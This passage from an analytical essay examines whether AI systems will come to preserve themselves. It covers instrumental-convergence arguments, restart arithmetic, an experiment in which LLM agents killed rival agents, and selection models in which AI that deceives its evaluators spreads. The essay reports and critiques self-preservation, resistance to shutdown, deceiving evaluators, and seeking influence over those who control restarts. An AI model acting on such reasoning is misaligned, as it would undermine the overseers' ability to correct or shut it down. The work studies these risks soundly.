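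Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose whichever it prefers of prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It should change its desires only if it likes "change and get *a*" better than keeping them and getting either prize. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it likes best, the agent keeps its desires with a probability of two thirds. Gallow considers this bias the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

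The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might see a different prize each day in a game that ends as soon as it takes one. With five equally uncertain prizes, the first has a one in five chance of being the best, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

### Does the preference for options favour survival?

Gallow argues that the last bias doesn't favour self-preservation, even though an agent that no longer exists has no options. The bias is towards choices that *might* lead to more choices, even if they are dangerous. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Every time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so if its desires are random, it will probably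 play.

The example proves that no general rule connects the two. But it is unusual, because the safe option leaves the agent alive with nothing further to decide. Normally, shutdown is the option that leaves no further choices. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent pick among nine. If we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer any of the ten over another, there is a 90% chance that its favorite is among the nine, and the agent will stay on to get it. If staying on led to one of the nine at random, the agent would be equally likely to prefer shutdown.

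So the case for self-preservation depends on how much control the agent would have if it survived. Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a formal study of power as an instrumental goal. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but thinks it may have limited predictive value, since we can't always rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

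Gallow has replied to some critics. One objected that single decisions are irrelevant, because instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position to pursue one's goals later. Gallow answered that he had started with the easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of decisions. The same critic complained that none of his models included the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow said he wanted to prove things about every decision an agent could face, rather than about one model. This is a good answer for the fifty-fifty result but works less well for survival because, as he acknowledges in his paper, whether an agent pursues survival depends on the details of its situation.

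A bigger limitation is that real AI systems don't get their goals at random. Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument, but he accepts that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than something arbitrary. Training could make self-preservation more likely, because companies want agents that complete long projects, and an agent usually has to keep running to complete one. It could also make self-preservation less likely, because companies could train agents to accept shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that arguments about power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about the agents, including technical assumptions about how they work.

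Even if an AI wants to survive, that desire might be weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor. They consider the exact strength of instrumental convergence arguments an open question.

### Survival of information as the goal of all life

Yamakawa and Matsuo make a much stronger claim than Omohundro or Bostrom. They treat survival, in the form of the survival of information, as the ultimate goal of all life. They begin with the need for such a goal. If powerful groups have no goal in common, each will pursue its own interests, and the strong will take resources from the weak. Yamakawa and Matsuo therefore look for a goal that as many forms of life as possible could share, including AI and any intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Their argument is roughly as follows:

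1. Life is a dynamically stable state, which uses energy to keep repairing and copying itself.
2. Such a state can maintain its structure only if the necessary information survives.
3. The survival of information would therefore be a desirable goal, because all life could share it.
4. There is no other promising candidate that is essentially different.
5. They therefore assume that the survival of information is the goal of life.

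A condition that something must meet to last need not be its goal. A restaurant has to pay its bills to stay open, but the owner may run it because she loves cooking. If a shared goal would prevent conflict, that is a good reason to adopt one, but not evidence that life already has one. The claim that there is no better candidate is also weak, because Yamakawa and Matsuo don't compare any candidates or consider that life as a whole may have no goal. Individual animals can want food or safety without sharing a purpose with every other living thing.

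Yamakawa and Matsuo also draw support from instrumental convergence. They write that it is hard to imagine anyone setting goals in advance for organisms that evolved in nature. The survival of information could instead be a subgoal that evolution has implicitly pursued. They cite the idea that organisms are arks carrying information into the future in their DNA.

Instrumental convergence doesn't explain why organisms carry their DNA into the future. It applies to an agent that has a final goal and can recognise useful means to it. Selection requires neither, so organisms can pass on their DNA without having any subgoal. Calling the survival of information a subgoal also does little to show that it is life's ultimate goal, because a subgoal serves some further goal.

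Selection favours variants that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, so it doesn't favour the survival of information in general either. A virus that kills its host can destroy far more genetic information than it carries. Even if every organism had the goal of preserving its own information, they would share that goal only as two people share the goal of getting the last seat on a train, which wouldn't prevent the conflicts that Yamakawa and Matsuo were trying to avoid.

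In Yamakawa's 2026 theory, the tendency to persist does not depend on goals, so the theory avoids attributing reasoning to evolution. But it offers no shared goal, so it can't serve the same purpose in the argument. The survival of information is easier to defend as a proposed goal for a digital society than as a goal all life already has.

### Would human-friendly goals turn into survival goals?

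Yamakawa and Matsuo also use instrumental convergence to explain why they expect human-friendly AI to become more concerned with its own survival. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would interfere with goals that come from outside. In their example, an agent uses a camera to read its reward, which is a number on a display. The agent learns to stick a piece of paper showing a better number over the display.

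Omohundro and Bostrom would generally expect an AI to resist such a drift. On their account, an agent protects its final goals and wants to survive only because survival serves those goals. An AI whose final goal was human welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if that was better for people.

In the camera example, the agent's goal may have been the number from the start, rather than what its designers meant the number to measure. Omohundro discusses the same mistake in a chess robot whose utility function refers to an internal count of its wins, which the robot can increase without winning. He thinks a utility function about what happens in the world would avoid this. Such a function would still be hard to write, and an AI with a badly specified goal could well resist correction. But instrumental convergence alone doesn't turn a human-friendly goal into a selfish one. Either the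 goal was wrong to begin with, or something else, such as selection, has to change it.

### Dormancy and restart

An AI agent could have less reason to stay active if it can restart later. Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that intelligent animals and people are particularly likely to cling to life because their death is generally irreversible, whereas a dormant digital agent can start again.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an agent expects to achieve a value of V = 10, measured by its own goals, if it continues to run. If somebody suspends it, there is a probability r that somebody will restart it from its stored state. Assume for now that the delay does no harm and the agent loses nothing in storage. Suspension then leaves it with an expected value of rV, so the cost to the agent is

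V − rV = (1 − r)V.

If r = 0, as in ordinary death, the agent loses the full 10 units of value when it is suspended. It loses 5 if r = 0.5, and only 0.1 if r = 0.99. If resisting suspension means giving up 1 unit, the agent should resist when r is below 0.9 and accept suspension when r is higher. Reliable restarts could remove most of the reason to resist without changing the agent's goals.

The agent still has reason to care about r. If r is 0.5, raising it to 0.99 is worth 4.9 to an agent that is about to go dormant. It might give up as much as that for extra copies of its stored state, or for influence over the people or machines that decide which agents to restart. Omohundro (2013) predicts that rational systems will keep redundant copies of their data in different places. Storing backups may be harmless, but gaining that kind of influence might not be.

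The agent's goals also have to survive, because a restart with different goals may be worth no more, by its present standards, than no restart at all. Suppose there is a 99% chance that somebody restarts the agent, but only a 90% chance that its goals are intact if they do. The probability of a useful restart is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and the expected loss from suspension rises from 0.1 to about 1.1. Bostrom similarly holds that, for software that can easily copy itself or switch bodies, keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental than preserving any particular body or program. He suggests that goal continuity might then be a key aspect of survival.

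Delay also matters if the agent's task is urgent. If the wait destroys a fifth of the value, suspension with r = 0.99 reduces expected value by 10 − 0.99 × 8 = 2.08, even if the agent's goals are safe. An agent that valued being active for its own sake would lose something during every hour of dormancy, even if it was certain of returning.

On the other hand, V should include only the value the agent adds. If another agent would do the same work equally well, suspending the first loses no value even when r = 0. A common goal could therefore weaken agents' wish to survive by making them replaceable. Omohundro, however, expects that a system with many copies will still want to preserve itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment.

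Yamakawa and Matsuo think on-demand activation also removes a source of conflict, because the society activates only the agents it needs, so active agents don't have to seek approval. But if r depends on being needed, agents have a reason to seem indispensable, for instance by keeping useful knowledge to themselves. Yamakawa and Matsuo also expect some members to remain active all the time, including those that maintain and reactivate stored agents. Dormant agents would depend entirely on these caretakers. The argument from dormancy is sound if agents trust whoever controls the restarts, but their dependence also gives them a strong interest in who that is.

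### The Sugarscape experiment

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) also tested whether AI agents act to preserve themselves when nobody tells them to. They put language models into a simulated world of 30 × 30 squares, based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy, staying still used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each energy source provided 50. Agents could also send messages, share energy, or kill other agents and take their energy.

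The instructions explained these rules, including that an agent would die if it ran out of energy, but did not tell the agents to survive. Masumori and Ikegami used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran a test with plentiful energy and no attacks only with GPT-4o-mini. In that test, the agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps.

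In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Masumori and Ikegami repeated this test with one extra sentence in the instructions, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was either safe or crossed a poisonous area, and the instructions warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

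| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Followed treasure instruction, safe path | Followed treasure instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
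| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training gave the models survival-oriented habits, and in places they write of "genuine survival instincts". But the results don't show a consistent instinct, because only GPT-4o strongly favoured its own survival in both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half of the trials but always walked into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of the trials with the standard prompt.

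The samples are also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83% would be five attacks out of six. This fell to one out of six with the "game" prompt, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

Another weakness of the treasure test is that avoiding the poison may be a sensible response to an impossible task, since an agent that dies on the way can't fetch anything. This would be close to Omohundro's reasoning, with survival as a means to an assigned goal, and would not show that the model valued survival more than the task.

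Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Some attackers apologised to their victims first, as a character in a story might. The agents' instructions may also have encouraged this behaviour. Agents received regular updates listing their parent, their descendants and the number of steps they had "survived", and were asked to describe their thoughts and feelings. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests, but the agents were still told that they would "die" without energy.

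GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt presented the situation as a game, and Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign that its aggression was otherwise genuine. The result would also make sense if the model was imitating whatever kind of scene the prompt suggested. They leave open whether the behaviour involves real goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

Imitation, if it is the explanation, doesn't fit neatly under design, reasoning or selection. Selection shaped the people who wrote the text, and the models picked up some of those people's habits without evolving themselves or working out that survival was useful. Such habits could still cause harm, since an agent could kill in imitation of a desperate person. But these habits may be easier to change through training than a conclusion that a capable agent can reach again from almost any long-term goal. The eight models date from 2024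 and 2025 and are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so their attack rates are a poor guide to what newer agents would do.

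## What selection among AI systems would favour

Selection could produce AI systems that preserve themselves even if nobody designed them to and none of them worked out that survival is useful. Whether it will do so depends largely on who or what decides which systems get copied.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three.

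Natural selection arguably acts on AI systems already. Variation comes from companies that train competing models and customers who adapt them to their own tasks. Inheritance comes from developers who modify an existing model, or reuse its design, code and training data in the next one. Reproduction depends on demand, since a model that many people pay for gets more chips to run on and has more influence on later models, while developers drop the ones that nobody wants.

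Hendrycks defines inheritance more broadly than Hintze did in his study of replicating language models. He counts any resemblance between one version and the next, even if nothing copies itself. In one of his examples, people abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread even though no browser copied itself. AI systems can likewise undergo selection without being alive in Hintze's sense.

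Training a single model also resembles selection, but only loosely. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) describes a neural network as starting with a large pool of random weight patterns, from which training strengthens the useful ones. Training doesn't add new variation to what the network has learned, so it is one directed round of selection, not a repeated cycle. The repeated cycle happens among whole models and agents, where a generation currently takes months.

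### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before adapting the theory to AI. Let f be an individual's fitness, z its value for some trait, and z′ the average value among its offspring. If F is the population's mean fitness, then

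change in mean z = Cov(f, z) / F + mean of [f × (z′ − z)] / F.

Cov(f, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part of the change that comes from selection. It is positive if fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. The rest of the change comes from differences between parents and offspring, such as mutations or deliberate redesign.

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, covers the case in which the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents. The last part of the equation is then zero, which leaves

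change in mean fitness = Var(f) / F.

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so mean fitness rises by 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009, to 1.109. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. The fitter half produces 1.2 / 2.2 = 54.5% of the next generation, so the new mean is 0.545 × 1.2 + 0.455 × 1.0 ≈ 1.109. After 25 generations the fitter kind makes up about 99% of the population, and little variance remains for selection to act on.

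The theorem fails if offspring differ enough from their parents. If offspring are on average 0.02 less fit than their parents, mean fitness in the example falls to 1.089. If designers make every offspring 0.1 fitter than its parent, mean fitness rises to 1.209, and eleven twelfths of the rise comes from design. Selection may therefore explain only a small part of the change when engineers or AI systems redesign each generation.

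Selection can still affect traits that nobody is trying to select. Suppose 60% of the fitter systems are hard to switch off, compared with 40% of the others. With exact copying, the share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 50.9% in one generation, whether or not this trait makes them fitter. Developers can cancel such weak selection with a small correction if they notice the trait. Removing it from 2% of the systems that would have inherited it would leave the share at 49.9%.

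### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, argues that AI systems that design their own successors will evolve very differently from organisms. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. The range of possible programs is also practically endless. Nearly all of them would crash or do nothing, but a tiny fraction could design further programs.

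He therefore replaces random mutation with a tree. At its root is the first program. Branches lead from each program to the ones it might design, and evolution never returns to an earlier program. Q(n|m) is the probability that program m designs program n. The fitness f(m) is the amount of computing power that people give to m's descendants. If y is the amount of a program in the population, then

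next y(n) = Q(n|m) × f(m) × y(m).

For example, one unit of a program with fitness 1.2 that designs A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time leaves 0.9 units of A and 0.3 of B. People control the fitness f because they decide which programs to run, but they don't control the design probabilities Q, because those depend on each program's code.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise in such a system, because selection can act only on the designs that programs propose. Suppose each program designs only one successor, and their fitnesses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. People give each program less computing power than the last, but they never have a better one to choose. A temporary fall in fitness may also be necessary to reach a much better program.

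What matters in the long run is a program's lineage exponent. Start with one unit of a program, and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows,

if this limit exists. It is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation.

Suppose program A has fitness 1.5 but all its descendants have fitness 1.0, while program B has fitness 1.0 and all its descendants have 1.2. A's lineage grows faster at first but never exceeds 1.5 times its starting size. If both start at the same size, B's lineage overtakes A's in the fourth generation and makes up 77% of the population after ten, because its long-run growth factor is 1.2 per generation and A's is 1.0. Selection in this model favours programs that design good designers, so a model that does well on today's tests could still produce weak successors.

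Harris also finds that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and almost all programs end up close to it, if reachable fitness has an upper limit and a condition called η-locking holds. Under η-locking, at least a fixed fraction η of every program's offspring are locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and only ever copy themselves.

Locking works because it keeps good designs from disappearing. Once a program with fitness 1.9 exists, its locked copies multiply by 1.9 each generation and eventually outgrow any lineage that grows more slowly in the long run. Almost the whole population ends up as locked copies that design nothing new. Exact copiers also took over some of Hintze's populations, but those populations stopped evolving long before they had found the best design.

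The guarantee is much weaker if each program is only assumed to have a probability of at least η of producing offspring as fit as itself. Mean fitness can then keep rising and falling, although its long-run geometric mean will be at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1, that lower bound is only a tenth of the highest reachable fitness.

High fitness does not guarantee good results for people. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness and is bounded above and below, average usefulness settles at the level expected at maximum fitness. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a very small share of such programs could outweigh the benefits of all the others.

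### Selection for deception

Harris's most worrying result applies when people judge AI systems by how useful they seem. He assumes that a system's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine ability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and that the two develop independently. Under η-locking and limited fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable values.

Suppose ability can add at most 1.0 to fitness and deception at most 0.3. A fully able and honest system has fitness 1.0, and an equally able but fully deceptive one has 1.3. If the population starts with equal numbers of each and they only copy themselves, 93% of it will be deceptive after ten generations. This can happen without people or the systems wanting it, as long as people give more resources to systems that impress them.

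Catching deceptive systems would help. If evaluators catch a fraction p of the deceptive systems and give them nothing, the average fitness of deceptive systems falls to 1.3 × (1 − p), which is below the honest systems' 1.0 once p exceeds about 23%. But selection would then favour the deceptive systems that are hardest to catch, so p would probably fall over time unless the evaluators also improved.

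Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the advantage of fooling human judges, but he acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests.

Programs in the model can't communicate, form alliances or adapt to what people do, and people don't adapt to them. Two programs can't combine their code, although real developers constantly borrow from one another. Ability and deception may not develop independently, because a more capable system is probably better at deceiving. The theorems also describe what happens after unlimited time, so they don't predict how soon deception would become common. Harris has shown that selection can favour deception under simple assumptions. This is a reason to look for deception in real systems, but we can't estimate from it how common deception will be.

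### How far AI already helps to build its successors

The model matters more if AI systems design their successors. Harris writes that they already play a substantial and growing part in this, but their contribution is hard to measure.

Asking the people who use the models is not enough. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for using a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also objected that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI research would accelerate substantially. METR has since examined such acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

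In Harris's terms, AI is taking over part of Q, the process that proposes new designs. It has not taken over f, because people still decide which models to train, run and sell. Many copies of several models work on a successor together with hundreds of people, so a new model does not have a single parent, unlike a program in Harris's tree. AI development therefore still looks like breeding, except that the AI systems being bred help to design their successors.

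### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

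Hendrycks thinks selection could favour AI systems that are hard to remove or less constrained by rules. A company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that is part of many daily operations. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a less responsible competitor tells its AI not to get caught, the competitor's AI has more options and will generally do better, so other companies may copy it. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

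Competition would also lead companies to give AI more freedom and check its work less. Hendrycks sees this in the history of the field. People could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but developers chose neural networks because they perform better, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Hendrycks also thinks many AI generations could pass within minutes if AI systems rewrite their own code.

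The example of the two companies depends on how often lawbreakers get caught and what happens to them. If a single scandal could ruin a company, the more cautious AI might be the fitter one. Developers of neural networks gave up transparency for performance, which made AI harder to control but did not make it selfish. Still, a system that is hard to remove has an advantage, and it could become hard to remove just by being useful. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

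### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many dogs have become meek and obedient because people often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding.

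The difference between dogs and lions is who controls their reproduction. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He starts with a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. This criticism is convincing because Lewontin's conditions show that some traits will spread, but not which ones.

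Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and the environment determines which survive. In AI development, people direct both the variation and the selection, because engineers make large, planned changes to systems, take ideas from competitors and choose what to release.

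Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could produce dangerous AI that no company wanted. Their counterexample is aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

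They admit that AI differs from aviation because it has far more uses and its workings are opaque, but reply that more uses will lead to more kinds of tests, and that breeders improved plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that customers can only punish failures they notice, and they may never learn that an AI has misled them, whereas passengers can recognise a plane crash.

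Boudry and Friederich object that an AI which hides its selfish aims from its breeders must already be selfish, so the argument from deception assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good reply to the idea of a scheming AI, but it doesn't work against Harris's result, because a system that makes its work look better than it is can spread without having any aims at all. Breeders who reward good impressions will select for deceptive behaviour by accident. Such behaviour is still very different from seeking power, and Harris doesn't claim that one leads to the other.

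Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it went "feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human control. Even then, they think intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A single AI might manage this. But if there are many, selection will still favour those whose plans lead to the most descendants, as in Harris's tree, even if each plans its successors carefully. The AI systems would have to coordinate to prevent this, and Hendrycks doubts that humans can manage such coordination.

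### Useful models and independent replicators

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that present language models have no drive to survive. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself, so natural selection has given organisms mechanisms that steer them away from danger. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. A language model has no such mechanisms. If the power fails, it stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply.

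Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that people select language models for usefulness. He expects this to make models submissive rather than dominant, and he worries more about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a user's delusions. This is similar to Harris's result, because in both cases people reward a model for the impression it makes on them.

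Heylighen's account fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than agents that carry out long tasks. Customers value such agents partly because they keep going and find ways around obstacles. Selection for usefulness could favour this persistence, and a persistent agent may also resist interruptions that its owner would want. Nor does usefulness rule out Hendrycks's concern, because the system that a company can't easily remove may be its most useful one.

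If AI agents could grow and reproduce independently, they might start to compete with people for the electricity they needed to make copies of themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour "virality", the ability to produce as many copies as possible, whether or not they were any use to people. Heylighen compares the result to an intelligent, adaptive computer virus. He concludes that giving AI agents the power to replicate is probably not a good idea.

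On this view, the danger comes less from what an AI is like at first than from how it gets copied. A model could be harmless while a company decides how many copies to run, but its descendants could become dangerous if copies escaped and began to vary. Models that anyone can download fall somewhere in between, because people still choose which ones to run and modify, but nobody controls the whole population. They are a little like house cats, which Boudry and Friederich describe as incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates.

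### A new major transition?

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the danger more urgent. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may emerge soon from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw much the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

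Evolvable AI could also change faster than organisms do. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, it could inherit improvements that its parent acquired, and improve by design instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. An article in Stuff suggests that a language model might work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes from one another.

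Boudry and Friederich think this kind of exchange makes AI evolution less Darwinian, because it tangles the lines of descent. But tangled lineages don't necessarily make evolution safe. Gene swapping makes bacterial lineages less distinct, but it also lets a gene for antibiotic resistance spread quickly through many of them. Code that helps AI systems copy themselves could spread the same way.

Müller and colleagues describe the possible outcome as a new "major transition" in evolution. Eörs Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in a 1995 book about events that changed how life is organised. Examples are the merger of microbes into complex cells, the origin of multicellular organisms and the formation of insect societies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry warns that evolvable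 AI could replace humans or at least dominate them.

This may not be a major transition in the full sense. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how life stores and transmits information from transitions that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Evolving AI would transmit information in a new way, but if separate AI systems merely replaced humans, no larger individual would have formed. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose a different transition, in which humans and AI come to function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes their idea as speculative.

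Yamakawa's society is more like a multicellular body, because its members are created when the society needs them and don't reproduce on their own. But a body's cells descend from cells that once lived independently, whereas his agents would be designed for the society from the start.

The dispute is mainly about how close uncontrolled AI evolution is. In *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter replying to the April paper, Boudry agreed that such evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's assessment of how close it was "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

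The principle makes the timing less important, though it doesn't show that Boudry is wrong about it. Müller and colleagues want people to keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. Some of this should be fairly easy while companies still decide where their models run, but much harder once copies had escaped. Full central control would have a significant drawback even now, because it would seem to rule out releasing models for anyone to download.

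Regulators would also have to know when a system had become evolvable enough to need such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds, which would examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it. Examining the wider system seems necessary, since a model that can't copy itself might be able to once someone gives it tools and a server.

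### How selection differs from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence depends on what a capable agent can work out for itself, so it could apply to a single AI on the first day it runs. Selection can work without planning or foresight, but it requires a population whose members vary and enough generations for small advantages to add up.

A fitter kind of AI system can need many generations to become common. Suppose one system in a million has fitness 1.2 and the rest have 1.0. With exact copying, the fitter kind takes about 76 generations to make up half the population. If a generation lasts six months, that is 38 years, and developers have plenty of time to notice. If a generation lasts an hour, the change takes just over three days.

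The two processes also favour somewhat different traits. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, even if it serves no goal, and it doesn't always favour the survival of the individual. Social insects evolved to die defending their nests because this helps their relatives reproduce. An AI that had evolved to spread might likewise do little to resist the loss of one copy if many others were running.

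Limiting who can copy AI systems would weaken selection, but it wouldn't stop a single capable system from deciding that it needs to stay on.

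## The argument that digital life can be sustainable where biological life cannot

Yamakawa's digital society would weaken both pressures. It would make new members only when it needed them, which would leave selection little to act on. Its agents could go dormant and restart later, which would give them less reason to resist a shutdown. His argument that such a society could outlast a human one consists of a single "thinking-process development diagram" and its explanation.

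### A diagram from mechanical engineering

Engineers used this kind of diagram to design machines. *Mechanical Design Support System Based on Thinking Process Development Diagram* (Mase, Kinukawa et al., 2002) describes software that uses it to separate a designer's requirements from the tasks, solutions and implementation that follow. The software also shows designers what was learned from earlier failures.

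The diagram also has a place in Japanese failure studies, a field meant to help people learn from accidents. According to *The Need for a Structured Expression of Failure*, Japanese businesses worked hard to compile case studies of their failures, but hardly anyone used them. Yotaro Hatamura, one of Mase's co-authors, and his colleagues thought the reports left out too much. In *Describing and Transferring the Decision Process*, a chapter of their engineering textbook, they argue that readers need to know how people reached a decision as well as what went wrong and how they fixed it.

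An engineer fills in the diagram from left to right. She states the problem, divides it into smaller problems, solves each of the smallest ones, and combines the solutions into a plan.

Hatamura and his colleagues give an example from a mountain hike in 2001, when the soles of a friend's boots came off. They had thought a boot had two functions, covering the top of the foot and protecting the bottom. When they looked at the broken boots, they recognised a third, passing the foot's movement to the sole. They tried to tie the boots with plastic bags, which didn't work, and then with a loop of string around the heel, which was hard to walk in. After more attempts, they found an arrangement of strings that lasted for the rest of the hike.

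They recommend recording rejected ideas along with the chosen one, and working out what else a decision might cause and what to do about it.

### Why Yamakawa expects biological life to fail

Yamakawa's top-level problem is that those who control powerful technology, whom he calls technological rulers, might destroy one another and much of life with them. His examples include nuclear winter and pandemics caused by engineered viruses. Yamakawa and Matsuo apply the term "technological ruler" to any life form or group whose technology gives it more influence than others in many situations, such as humans today or the major powers among them.

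He doesn't expect technology to stop advancing, and relies here on the "intelligence principle" of Steven Dick, a former head of NASA's history division. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposed that the effort to keep, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution. On this principle, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Writing about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Dick argued that a civilisation that survives for more than a thousand years after inventing computers will almost certainly have become "postbiological", with artificial intelligence in the majority.

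Dick's principle is an assumption. He adopted it because there was no robust theory of cultural evolution, so he had to extrapolate current trends using very general evolutionary ideas. He also justified it partly by competition, since a society that fails to improve its intelligence may lose to one that does. A society without rivals would be under less pressure to improve. Yamakawa nevertheless expects the principle to apply to the digital society, and thinks that society's technology could develop rapidly "until a breaking point is reached".

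He divides the top-level problem as follows:

- Rule by those who are not the wisest. Rulers need enough intelligence to govern powerful technology, but children's brains have to resemble their parents' brains, so humans can't improve theirs quickly.
- Exponential self-replication. This causes three further problems:
  - Homogeneity: groups of similar individuals are less creative.
  - Conflict: individuals and groups fight over resources.
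  - Waste: populations use whatever is available instead of what they need.

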